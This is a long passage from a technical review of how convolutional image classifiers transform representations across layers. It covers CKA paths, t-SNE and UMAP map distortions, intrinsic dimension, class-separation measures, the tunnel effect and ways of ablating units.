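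To measure progress, Lange and colleagues draw the shortest path from a layer to the labels and find the point on it closest to the next layer. This splits the step between the two layers into progress along the path and deviation from it. For a short step of length d at an angle φ to the path, progress is about d cos φ and deviation about d sin φ.

The path for the four images of cats and dogs is small enough to check by hand. Layer 1 has a class unit and a detail unit. Suppose the next layer, Q, adds a mixed unit that responds to cats outdoors and dogs indoors, and the layer after it, R, doubles the class unit. The table gives each unit's activation on the images it responds to, and each layer's distance to the labels by ordinary angular CKA.

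| Layer | Class unit | Detail unit | Mixed unit | Distance to the labels (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 2 | None | 0.79 |
| Layer Q | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Layer R | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.34 |

The step from layer 1 to Q is 0.62 radians long and is all deviation, because it is at right angles to the direction of the labels. The step from Q to R is equally long but points straight at the labels, so it is all progress. The two steps meet at 60° because R partly reverses the change Q made. The path from layer 1 through Q and R to the labels is 1.57 radians long, exactly twice the length of the shortest path.

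### Drawing the path

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns a table of distances into a picture. It starts from the distance δ_ij between every pair of layers and looks for positions y_i that reproduce these distances as closely as possible, by minimising a quantity called stress:

stress = Σ (δ_ij − ‖y_i − y_j‖)²

A two-dimensional plot usually can't match every distance. In the cat and dog example, plotting the other five distances correctly leaves layers 1 and R 0.57 apart instead of 0.59.

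Lange and colleagues first placed the layers on a 20-dimensional sphere. Twenty was the smallest number of dimensions that reduced the stress by at least 99% compared with two dimensions. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions in which the points varied most. For reference, they added the pixels, the labels and 15 points along the shortest path between them.

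In the resulting plots, the network's path bows away from the shortest path and then returns towards the labels. ResNets of many sizes and VGGs, all trained on CIFAR-10, follow nearly the same curve when plotted together. Given the same CIFAR-10 images, networks trained on TinyImageNet, a different set of photographs, start along this curve but then branch off and end elsewhere. The CIFAR-10 networks' similarity therefore depends on what they learned, not only on their design.

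The smoothness of the curve is less informative, because PCA turns even a random walk in many dimensions into a smooth curve that goes out and comes back. Two dimensions can't show a long series of turns in different directions. To tell whether a path is smooth, one has to measure its turns before applying PCA.

### Right-angle turns and long detours

Lange and colleagues measured the turns in ResNets of various depths and widths and in four VGGs. Each step was one residual block, or one convolutional block in a VGG. They expected steps to be shorter in deeper networks, which can divide the task into more parts, and on average they were. But even very deep networks had a few steps about as long as the longest in shallow ones. Training lengthened the steps, especially in shallow networks.

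Training did not straighten the path, though they had also expected it to, since gradient descent adjusts every layer to reduce the same error. After training, the angles clustered just above 90°, and in shallow and wide networks the angles were sharper on average than before. Overall, training had little effect on the angles.

Chance would produce a right angle, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) uses this as a baseline for the path of a single word through a language model. It measures the turn itself, so 0° means straight on, and treats turns below 80° as evidence of a straight path and turns above 100° as sharp. Lange and colleagues point out that chance does not explain why the paths were straighter before training. One possible reason is that untrained layers all have the same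 kind of random weights and so change the similarity table in similar ways, whereas training gives the layers different functions, so their steps no longer line up.

The sideways movement was also large. In the 2022 version, Lange and colleagues reported about 0.3 radians of deviation for every 0.1 radians of progress, or a step 72° away from the direction of the labels. The revised paper omits this figure but compares networks of different depths and widths. Deeper networks progressed less and deviated less per step, almost in proportion to their depth. Wider ResNets progressed more and deviated less. Most of the progress came in the last few layers, with only a little in the early ones.

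Lange and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the detours:

- The measure may be wrong for the purpose, and the path may be short by some other measure.
- Networks may simply fail to find efficient paths.
- The path may be the shortest that the network's design allows.

Lange and colleagues found the same broad pattern with the Procrustes angle, which is some evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on the choice of measure. But the Procrustes angle also ignores rotation and uniform scaling, so the test was not very demanding. They suspect that a measure of how hard a layer's task is would not be symmetric, because a function can be easy to compute but hard to reverse. No one has yet tested whether networks could take more efficient paths than they do. A researcher could penalise long paths during training and see whether accuracy suffers.

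The limits of the network's design must explain at least part of the detour. Every point on the shortest path is a weighted sum of the pixels' table and the labels' table, so a layer at such a point would have to hold the pixels along with a faint but perfect copy of the labels. To follow this path, the first block would already have to classify every image correctly, which a few small filters cannot do.

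Lange and colleagues argue instead from the number of weights, which is usually smaller than the number of dimensions in which a layer could move. A block in the first stage of their narrowest ResNets has 4,608 weights but could move in 499,499 dimensions. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the number of dimensions depends on how many images the experimenter uses. Their finding that wider networks deviate less is better evidence, since each layer of a wide network has more freedom. None of this explains why the turns should be close to 90°.

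A plot of a path should therefore come with the angles and a measure of the detour. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) compares the length of a word's path through a language model with the direct distance between its ends, and averages the turns along the path. The layers of a language model share one set of coordinates, so a single word has its own path. In a ResNet, an image has a path like this only within a stage, where the skip connections add values channel by channel. For a whole convolutional network, the equivalent measure is the direct angular CKA distance divided by the sum of the step lengths. This ratio is 1 for a straight path and 0.5 for the example's path from layer 1 to the labels.

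### Maps of the images

Plotting each layer as a point shows how far the representation moves but not which images move. To see which images move, researchers commonly plot each image as a point, using t-SNE (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) or UMAP (McInnes et al., 2018). Both methods place similar images close together on a flat map without using the labels, which the researcher adds afterwards as colours.

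*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) sets out the t-SNE calculation. For each image i, with activations x_i, the algorithm first converts distances into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

where k runs over all the other images. If the other images are at distances of 1, 2 and 3 and σ_i is 1, the probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. These are equivalent to about 1.7 equally likely neighbours. This effective number of neighbours is called the perplexity. The user picks one value for the whole map, and the algorithm adjusts σ_i for each image to match it.

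The algorithm then averages the two directions to get p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2N, and defines a similar quantity for the positions y_i on the map:

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

Finally, it moves the points by gradient descent to minimise the mismatch

KL = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

Separating two close neighbours increases this sum a lot, while putting two dissimilar images near each other increases it only a little. The map therefore preserves neighbourhoods better than long distances. MDS, by contrast, is designed to match long and short distances alike.

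UMAP links each image to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default. The link from image i to neighbour j has strength w_ij = exp(−(d − ρ_i)/σ_i), where d is the distance between them, ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σ_i is a scale set for image i. UMAP combines the strengths in the two directions into w_ij + w_ji − w_ij w_ji. It then pulls linked images together on the map and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. The minimum-distance setting controls how tightly it can pack the points. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) treat t-SNE and UMAP as members of one family, since both minimise the mismatch between pairwise similarities in the data and on the map.

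### Making maps of different layers comparable

If a researcher fits a separate map to each of two layers, an image at the top left of one may be at the bottom right of the other even if its neighbours are the same. Neither method fixes the map's orientation, and different starting positions can lead to different final layouts. Liu and colleagues stress that, unlike PCA, these methods have no formula that converts one image's activations into a position. Each position depends on all the other images, so a new layer can't simply be added to an old map.

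Rotating one map to fit the other does not always align them. If four clusters are in the order A, B, C, D around a square in one map and A, C, B, D in the other, no rotation or reflection will make them match, even though both maps may represent their layers equally well. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2016), noted that small changes in the data often produce large rearrangements of this kind.

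They also tried starting each layer's map from the previous layer's finished map. This was a poor solution because each later map began from a layout that was probably already better, so the sequence partly showed t-SNE's progress rather than the network's. Instead, they made one t-SNE map from a random start and used it as the starting layout for every layer.

Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, used a similar method with UMAP to compare intact networks with ablated ones. They made the shared starting layout from the test images, with a large minimum distance to spread the points out well. After fitting each layer, they aligned its map to the previous layer's with a Procrustes fit that could shift and rescale the map as well as rotate or reflect it. This removes differences in orientation that come from the method rather than the network.

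The shared start makes successive maps look more alike than separate fits would. Rauber and colleagues drew a trail for each of 2,000 handwritten digits through the four hidden layers of a fully connected network. The clusters were stable, and few digits moved between them. Some of this stability may come from the starting layout, so it would be worth repeating the plot from several different ones. The Procrustes step also rescales each map, so the picture cannot show whether the whole representation has expanded or shrunk.

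Putting all the activations on a single map avoids the need to align separate maps. Rauber and colleagues did this for one layer at six points in training, by stacking the activation matrices and running t-SNE once on all 12,000 rows. Stacking works because each column stands for the same unit throughout. It would work equally well for one layer before and after an ablation, but not for different layers, because their columns don't correspond.

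For different layers, a joint method can fit all the maps at the same time and penalise movement between them:

total = Σ_l KL_l + λ Σ_l Σ_i ‖y_i(l) − y_i(l + 1)‖²

where y_i(l) is the position of image i on the map of layer l. A small λ lets the maps drift apart, while a large one hides real changes. The apparent smoothness of the sequence therefore depends on a setting that the researcher chooses.

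### The neighbourhood hit

Rauber and colleagues scored each map by its neighbourhood hit, the share of a point's k nearest neighbours that belong to its own class, averaged over all points:

NH = (1/N) Σ_i (same-class images among the k nearest neighbours of i) / k

If four of an image's six nearest neighbours are in its class, the image contributes 4/6 to the score. With ten equally common classes, randomly scattered points would score about 10%. Rauber et al. and Meyes et al. both used six neighbours (k = 6).

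The table gives some of the results from 2016. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and the last hidden layer comes just before the class scores.

| Images and network | What the map shows | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89.1% |
| MNIST, fully connected | Last hidden layer, untrained | 83.8% |
| MNIST, fully connected | Last hidden layer, trained | 98.4% |
| SVHN, fully connected | Last hidden layer, untrained | 20.9% |
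| SVHN, fully connected | First hidden layer, trained | 52.8% |
| SVHN, fully connected | Last hidden layer, trained | 67.0% |
| SVHN, convolutional | Last hidden layer, trained | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Last hidden layer, trained | 53.4% |

The untrained MNIST network scores 83.8% because the digits are already well separated as pixels. A high score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score for the pixels or for an untrained network. Meyes and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on handwritten Japanese characters and found that the score rose with depth. By the second convolutional layer, it was higher than the score for the images themselves.

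Both groups calculated the neighbourhood hit from positions on the map, so the score depends on the mapping method as well as the network. The CIFAR-10 network labelled 78.7% of the images correctly from the same activations that gave a neighbourhood hit of 53.4%. Finding the nearest neighbours in the full activation space would avoid the map's distortion, and it only requires changing the input.

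### What the maps distort

The gaps between clusters in a t-SNE map don't reliably show how separated the clusters are in the data. Bergam and colleagues proved that for any data set with distinct clusters, another data set with almost no separation has exactly the same t-SNE maps. This happens because adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator of p(j|i) by exp(−C/2σ_i²), which cancels and leaves p(j|i) unchanged.

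Suppose that images are 1 apart within a cluster and 2 apart across clusters. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes these to 10.05 and 10.20. The map stays the same, although the clusters have almost merged. The silhouette score detects the difference. For image i it is

s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other images in its own cluster and b the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The average over all images drops from 0.5 to 0.015 in this example. The neighbourhood hit would not change even in the full space, since adding a constant leaves the order of the neighbours as it was.

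Rauber and colleagues wrote that clear separation between classes on a map surely implies an easy classification task. This is reasonable if it means that an image's neighbours reveal its class, but wrong if it means that the classes are far apart. Liu and colleagues found a related problem when they used t-SNE to map CIFAR-10 images passed through a ResNet-18. Some images appeared inside well-separated clusters even though the network's predictions for them were uncertain, so the map made the classes look more distinct than they were.

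Cluster size is also unreliable, because t-SNE uses a larger σ_i where images are sparse and a smaller one where they are dense. A loose cluster and a tight one can therefore look about equally large.

Some clusters in a map are not in the data. Liu and colleagues drew 500 points from two overlapping clouds and mapped them with perplexities of 5 and 50. A perplexity of 5 broke the clouds into many small pieces. To detect this, they measure how much each point's position in the map shifts when its data changes slightly, and recommend a perplexity high enough that few points are very sensitive.

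But a split can also reflect a real difference between images. On the SVHN maps, each digit formed two clusters. Rauber and colleagues looked at the images and found that one cluster contained dark digits on light backgrounds and the other light digits on dark ones. When they converted the images to outlines, which removes this difference, and trained new networks, the double clusters disappeared. Accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points in the fully connected network and by 0.65 in the convolutional one. This is much stronger evidence than the map alone, because it confirmed a prediction in a new experiment.

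The stability of the maps is less clear. Bergam and colleagues proved that two data sets with nearly identical distances between their points can have completely different maps. They also destroyed a map of two clear clusters by adding one point at the centre of the data. In many dimensions, such a point is closer to most images than they are to one another. But Liu and colleagues found that deleting one image from a CIFAR-10 set changed the positions of the others by only about 4%. The results are compatible because Bergam and colleagues placed their point to disrupt the map as much as possible. Ordinary maps are probably fairly stable, but a difference between two of them is weak evidence of a difference between two layers.

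Outliers are also hard to see on a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can't place one point much further out than all the rest, and in practice it often put distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. The images whose enormous activations cause block structure could therefore look unremarkable on the map, although they dominate linear CKA.

The critical review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) describes a fragmented field that has left users without clear guidance. For maps of network layers, a sensible minimum is to report a number computed in the full activation space for each pattern the map seems to show.

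| Pattern in the picture | Number to report with it |
|---|---|
| The path of layers is smooth or direct | Angles between steps, and direct distance divided by path length |
| Classes form separate groups | Neighbourhood hit in the full space |
| Two clusters are far apart | Silhouette score in the full space |
| A cluster is tight or loose | Average distance between its images |
| A class is split in two | Silhouette score of the two halves, over several starts and perplexities |
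| An image moves between two layers | Share of its nearest neighbours that change |
| No image is an outlier | Largest distance of any image from the layer's mean |

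## What the layers add and what they discard

CKA measures how much the representation changes between two layers, but not what kind of change occurred. A large change could mean that the second layer moved the classes further apart, discarded information about the background or merely stretched the representation along one direction. Researchers therefore also measure how many dimensions the images' representations occupy in each layer, how well the classes separate, and how much the details of the original images still determine which representations are close together.

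### Intrinsic and effective dimension

A layer may produce 100,000 activations per image, but the images usually vary in far fewer ways. The intrinsic dimension is the minimum number of coordinates needed to locate each image. If the images differed only in the angle of one object, the intrinsic dimension would be 1, however many units responded.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it with a method called TwoNN, which needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions the volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius. The chance that r₂ is more than μ times r₁ is therefore μ^(−d), and fitting this to N images gives

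d = N / Σ_i log(r₂/r₁)_i

In two dimensions, an image's second-nearest neighbour is typically 65% further away than its nearest. The difference falls to 5% in 20 dimensions and 1% in 100. The method works on curved arrangements, but it assumes that images are evenly spread around each image as far as its second-nearest neighbour, and it underestimates dimensions above about 20.

Effective dimension measures how evenly the variance is spread over the principal components:

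effective dimension = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

where λ_i is the variance along component i. In the example with two cats and two dogs, the class and detail directions have equal variances in layer 1, so the effective dimension is 2. In layer 2 the variances are in the ratio 16 to 4, and it falls to 400/272 = 1.47. The two kinds of dimension can disagree. Images evenly spaced around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because an angle is enough to locate each one, but an effective dimension of 2.

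### The rise and fall across convolutional networks

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight VGGs and five ResNets. They used 500 images from each of the seven largest classes and averaged the results over classes. In the VGGs and ResNets, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose to between 100 and 120 at 20–40% of the network's depth, then fell steadily. In the last hidden layer, measured on about 2,000 images from all classes, it ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to 25 in AlexNet.

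The curve depends on training. It was nearly flat in a VGG-16 with random weights. In a small network trained on MNIST with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the estimate grew in the second half of the network. In VGG-16, the estimate kept rising after the number of activations had begun to shrink, so the rise does not simply follow the width of the layers.

Ansuini and colleagues suspected that the early layers remove differences in brightness and contrast, which dominate the pixels but say little about the class. To test this, they changed each MNIST image x to

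x + λξ

where ξ is a random number between 0 and 1, the same for every pixel of the image, and λ = 100. Two images then count as neighbours mainly if their values of ξ are close, so the data look almost one-dimensional. The estimate for the pixels dropped from about 13 to 3. On the original digits, the network's curve had no initial rise, but a network trained on the altered digits showed the rise and fall seen in large networks, and still classified about 98% of the digits correctly.

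This shows that a strong, irrelevant direction can produce the early rise. In *Prune and distill* (2022), Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues give more direct evidence that trained networks suppress such directions. They sampled 250 units from each layer of a VGG-16 and measured their activations on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. For each unit, they computed the mutual information between its activation and a property of the image patch it responds to, then divided by the property's entropy, so that a value of 1 would mean the activation completely determines the property.

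Training removed much of the information about brightness in the first layer. The weights of a trained 3×3 filter tend to sum to about zero, as they do in a simple edge detector, so adding the same amount to every pixel hardly changes the output. Information about contrast peaked in the third convolutional layer, and information about edge orientation peaked in the fifth. Both then fell below their levels in an untrained network.

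Muratore and colleagues also built hybrid networks with trained weights up to a chosen layer and random weights after it. In these hybrids, information about contrast kept increasing through the random convolutional layers. Its decline in the trained network is therefore a result of training, whereas part of the decline in orientation information occurred even in random layers. All these scores describe single units, and a property that can't be read from any single unit may still be readable from many units together.

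### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, reproduced the rise and fall in estimated intrinsic dimension across the layers of AlexNet, VGGs and ResNets, but proved that it cannot be a change in the intrinsic dimension itself. Their proof defines the dimension at an image x as the exponent d for which the share of the data within a small radius r of x shrinks roughly as r^d.

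Convolutions, ReLU, pooling, batch normalisation with fixed statistics and skip connections are all Lipschitz functions, which means they never increase a distance by more than a fixed factor L. Every image within r of an image x therefore ends up within Lr of the new position of x. As the radius shrinks, the share of the data around the new position cannot fall faster than it did around x, so the dimension there is at most d, the dimension around x. It can be lower, for example when a layer flattens a sheet into a line.

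The altered MNIST digits already pointed to this problem. Adding an independent random brightness should raise the true dimension by about one, yet the estimate fell by ten. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the same effect, in which stretching one coordinate enough reduces the measured dimension to one, whatever the true dimension. A network that undoes the stretch will therefore appear to add dimensions. On that paper's synthetic data, however, the estimate fell steadily with depth.

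Schulte and Rügamer looked for a quantity that does follow the curve and found the entropy of the variances,

S = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

where p_i = λ_i / Σλ is the share of variance along component i. Like effective dimension, entropy is high when many directions matter about equally. It closely tracked the TwoNN estimate in AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and in transformers. On this reading, early layers even out the variance and late layers concentrate it again, which fits the removal of brightness and contrast well.

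In an older study, Ansuini and colleagues counted the principal components needed to reach 90% of the variance in VGG-16 and found much the same profile in trained and untrained networks. This does not fit easily with the idea that the entropy curve reflects the spread of variance, since training should then have changed the count too. The discrepancy may arise because the count and the entropy weight small components differently, but an entropy curve for untrained convolutional networks would be a better test.

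### Is a low final dimension good?

Across the 14 networks, Ansuini and colleagues found that those with a lower intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer made fewer errors on new images (r = 0.94 between dimension and error). Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, found the opposite for effective dimension. Among 52 ImageNet models from 13 families, mostly convolutional, those with a higher effective dimension before the classifier tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.50, or 0.67 after adjusting for the number of weights).

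These findings are compatible. Suppose a network collapsed each of ten classes to a single point and placed the ten points equally far apart. The effective dimension would be 9, because the class centres vary equally in nine directions, but the intrinsic dimension would be 0. A network that approaches this arrangement lowers the intrinsic dimension and may raise the effective dimension. Among 11 networks that Yadav trained on CIFAR-10, effective dimension ranged from 1.9 in the least accurate to 4.2 in the most accurate, well below 9.

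Yadav also found that more accurate networks compress more: accuracy correlates negatively (r = −0.65) with the logarithm of the last layer's effective dimension divided by the first layer's. Since accurate networks also finish with a higher effective dimension, they probably start with a much higher one. Correlations across such different designs cannot show that the geometry causes the accuracy. Testing that requires experiments that deliberately alter the geometry.

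### Measuring the distance between classes

The accuracy of a linear probe cannot exceed 100%, so probes reveal little about further separation once the classes are easy to tell apart. A ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them has no such ceiling. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, defined it from two matrices:

SS_w = (1/n) Σ_k Σ_i (x_ki − x̄_k)(x_ki − x̄_k)ᵀ

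SS_b = (1/n) Σ_k n_k (x̄_k − x̄)(x̄_k − x̄)ᵀ

D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺)

Here x_ki is the activation vector of image i in class k, x̄_k is the mean vector of that class, n_k is the number of images in it, and x̄ is the mean vector of all n images. The symbol ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts SS_b only along directions where the class means differ. D is small when the classes are well separated.

Simpler versions divide the total variance within classes, Tr(SS_w), by the total variance between classes, Tr(SS_b). This changes the result even in the two-unit example. In layer 1, the class unit has a variance of 1 between classes and the detail unit has a variance of 1 within them, so this ratio is 1. Doubling the class unit's output in layer 2 quadruples its variance and lowers the ratio to 0.25. But D is 0 in both layers, because the detail unit varies at right angles to the difference between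 cats and dogs and so doesn't make them harder to separate.

### The law of data separation

He and Su found that in many trained networks D falls by about the same factor at every layer:

D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0

where D_0 is the value for the raw images and ρ is between 0 and 1. In a 20-layer fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, ρ was 0.818. At that rate D halves every 3.45 layers and falls to about 2% of its original value over 19. In nine such networks, the correlation between log D and depth was −0.997 or stronger. AlexNet and VGG-13 also followed the law on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, though less exactly.

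The law describes the training images late in training. In the 20-layer network it appeared around epoch 100 of 600. Before training, D could even increase with depth. He and Su offer one reason why equal factors might be useful. If a small disturbance changes every layer's factor q_l by ε, the overall reduction R = q₁q₂… changes by about εR Σ 1/q_l. For a fixed R, this change is smallest when all the factors are equal. With two layers and R = 0.25, factors of 0.5 and 0.5 give a change of ε, while factors of 0.25 and 1 give 1.25ε. The argument assumes that the disturbance is equally large in every layer, which He and Su consider improbable.

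The law has exceptions in convolutional networks. It disappeared when He and Su left out batch normalisation. In ResNets it held from one residual block to the next but not from layer to layer, and it was less clear in ResNet-18 than in shallower ResNets. Some networks that did well on new images did not follow it at all.

According to *spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, the amount of noise in training and the strength of the nonlinearity determine whether all layers improve class separation equally or the shallow or deep ones improve it more. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, separation improves at least geometrically in networks with no nonlinear functions. The proof concerns the simple ratio, which a linear map can reduce, as doubling the class unit did. It therefore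 need not contradict He and Su, who consider nonlinearity essential because linear maps leave D roughly unchanged.

Recent evidence on convolutional networks is indirect. In the training He and Su describe, early layers reduce D first and later layers catch up, whereas Sciandra and colleagues saw the within-to-between ratio rise in early layers. The two studies used different ratios, so the discrepancy does not refute the law, but it is a reason to measure D directly in current networks before relying on the law.

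### The tunnel

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, described a sharper division between layers. They trained a linear probe on every layer and found the first layer whose probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. They called the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. The table also gives the result for a 98% threshold. CINIC-10 is a larger set of photographs with ten classes.

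| Network | Training images | Layer at 95% | Layer at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

In the VGGs, well over half the layers add almost nothing to probe accuracy. The boundary between these layers and the rest is less clear in ResNet-34, where raising the threshold that defines it by three points moves it nine layers on CIFAR-10.

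The layers in the tunnel still change the representation. In VGG-19, images of the same class moved closer together and the class centres moved apart. The numerical rank fell to about the number of classes. Masarczyk and colleagues defined this rank as the number of singular values of the covariance matrix above a thousandth of the largest. Accuracy fell sharply when they reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, so the tunnel is not idle in the sense sometimes suggested for block structure.

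The length of the tunnel depends more on the number of classes than on the number of images. A ResNet-34 reached the 95% threshold at layer 9 when trained on 30% of the CINIC-10 classes, and at layer 17 when trained on all ten. Making a fully connected network deeper only lengthened the tunnel.

The compression makes the network harder to reuse for other tasks. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then trained probes on their layers to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and then declined along with the rank. Differences that do not matter for the original ten classes may be needed to tell new classes apart.

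At first sight, the tunnel contradicts the law of data separation, in which late layers contribute as much as early ones. But equal reductions in D do not bring equal gains in accuracy. Take two equally common classes that follow normal distributions of equal spread along one direction:

| D | Accuracy of the best linear classifier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 97.7% |
| 0.0625 | 99.997% |

D falls by a factor of four with each row, but the first reduction adds 13.6 percentage points and the second adds only 2.3. So a network could follow the law exactly and still have a long tunnel.

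### Which image details survive

Neither dimension nor class separation reveals what kind of information a layer suppresses. Mahaut and Baroni tested three simple properties of photographs from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet:

- **Edge density:** the proportion of pixels that an edge detector marks as edges.
- **Colour warmth:** the strength of red compared with blue, averaged over the image.
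- **Texture:** how much the changes in intensity between pixels vary.

From 2,000 images, they took the 100 highest, 100 middle and 100 lowest on each property, which gave nine groups. They then calculated the average share of an image's ten nearest neighbours that belong to at least one of that image's groups, a score similar to the neighbourhood hit.

Colour strongly influenced neighbourhoods in every model. Random neighbours would score 15.2%, because some images belong to more than one group, but the score was above 48% in the early layers of all four models. It fell considerably in the late layers of the two classifiers, ConvNeXt and ViT, but remained high in DINOv2 and iGPT. In iGPT, it rose to 51% in the middle layers, then fell slightly.

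Mahaut and Baroni measured whether neighbours have similar meanings, using photographs that several people had named. For each pair of images, they divided the number of shared names by the total number of different names. For example, a pair with one image named "dog" and "puppy" and the other named "dog" and "animal" would score 1/3. For 50 images and their neighbours, this score rose with depth in every model except iGPT, where it was low throughout and highest in the middle layers.

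DINOv2 therefore groups images by meaning in its late layers while preserving their low-level similarities. A network can evidently represent meaning without suppressing these details, and classifiers plausibly suppress them because of their training objective. But the models also differ in size, and ConvNeXt is the only convolutional network among the four. Running the same test on a ConvNeXt trained without labels would separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture.

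A falling score also doesn't prove that the information is gone. In layer 2 of the cat and dog example, each image's nearest neighbour is the other image of the same kind of animal, whatever the setting, yet the detail unit still records the setting perfectly. A linear probe for colour or texture would show whether a late layer has lost the property or only given it less weight.

### Where the stages line up

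The measurements on convolutional classifiers give these positions:

| Measurement | Network and training images | Course over depth |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness information in single units | VGG-16, ImageNet | Already low after the first layer |
| Contrast information in single units | VGG-16, ImageNet | Peaks at layer 3 |
| Orientation information in single units | VGG-16, ImageNet | Peaks at layer 5 |
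| Estimated intrinsic dimension | VGGs and ResNets, ImageNet | Peaks at 20–40% of depth |
| Class information in single units | VGG-16, ImageNet | Low for the first half, then rises |
| Probe accuracy | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | Near its final level at layer 7 of 19 |
| D | AlexNet and VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | Falls by a similar factor at each layer |

In networks trained on ImageNet, representations change in a fairly consistent order across the layers. Brightness loses its influence first. The estimated dimension then peaks at about the depth where units are most informative about edges, and class information grows as the dimension falls. The late drop in retained detail in ConvNeXt also fits this order.

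In VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, probes are almost as accurate as the whole network at a depth where class information in the ImageNet network has barely begun to rise. Muratore and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on samples of VGG-16 units, and these too improved mainly in the second half of the network, so the difference between measuring single units and whole layers does not fully explain the gap. The number of classes is a more likely explanation, since Masarczyk and colleagues found that having fewer classes moves the boundary to an earlier layer. The depth at which class information appears therefore depends on both the network and its task, and a result from CIFAR-10 may not carry over to ImageNet.

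Compression can also be abrupt. The rank of ResNet-34's representations jumped at layer 29, at the end of its second-to-last stage, although TwoNN estimates in ResNets fall smoothly at similar depths. The networks were trained on different images, and rank counts even very weak directions, which have little effect on TwoNN estimates. Computing both measures on the same network would show whether they still disagree, and would require only the activation matrices.

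## Ways of removing units, and which units matter

Measurements on an intact network show what a layer does to the images but not which units are responsible, so researchers remove units and record how much accuracy the network loses. The result depends on where in the computation they intervene, what value they substitute, and whether they remove units one at a time or in groups. These choices explain part of a long dispute over whether units that respond mainly to one class are important.

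### Why zero is not the same as absent

An experimenter can silence a channel by setting its incoming weights to zero, as Meyes and colleagues did, or by clamping it, which means overwriting its computed activations with a fixed value.

Zeroing the weights doesn't always silence the channel. A unit with a bias of 0.4 and no other input still outputs 0.4 for every image, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, set the bias to zero too. If batch normalisation follows the convolution, even that is not enough. Suppose the channel's stored mean is −3 and its standard deviation is 2, with a learned scale of 1 and a shift of 0. Once the weights and bias are zero, batch normalisation turns the constant 0 into (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, and ReLU lets it through. The channel now responds fairly strongly to every image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues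 (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, avoided this problem by clamping the activations themselves. (Morcos also led the work on projection-weighted CCA.)

A channel clamped at zero still differs from one that never existed, because training has adjusted the next layer to the channel's usual output. If the channel's average activation is 2 and a channel in the next layer gives it a weight of 0.5, clamping lowers the later channel's sum by 1 on average. Batch normalisation still subtracts the old mean, which includes the missing 1, so with a standard deviation of 2 the later channel's output falls by half a standard deviation for a typical image. Values just above zero drop below it, and ReLU sets them to zero. In a network without batch normalisation, the learned biases cause the same problem.

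In a ResNet, clamping a channel at zero inside a residual block, before the addition, removes only what the block would have added, whereas clamping it after the addition also erases everything the skip connection carried forward in that channel from earlier blocks.

### What to put in the unit's place

Several replacement values are in use:

| Method | Value the unit takes on each image |
|---|---|
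| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a reference set of images |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another, randomly chosen image |
| Peak ablation | Its most common value |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that changes the network's output least on average |

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) introduced peak ablation, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced optimal ablation. Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a unit's activation can do damage. Deletion removes the information the unit carried about the image. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers treat the image as a different one or receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion reflects what the unit normally contributes.

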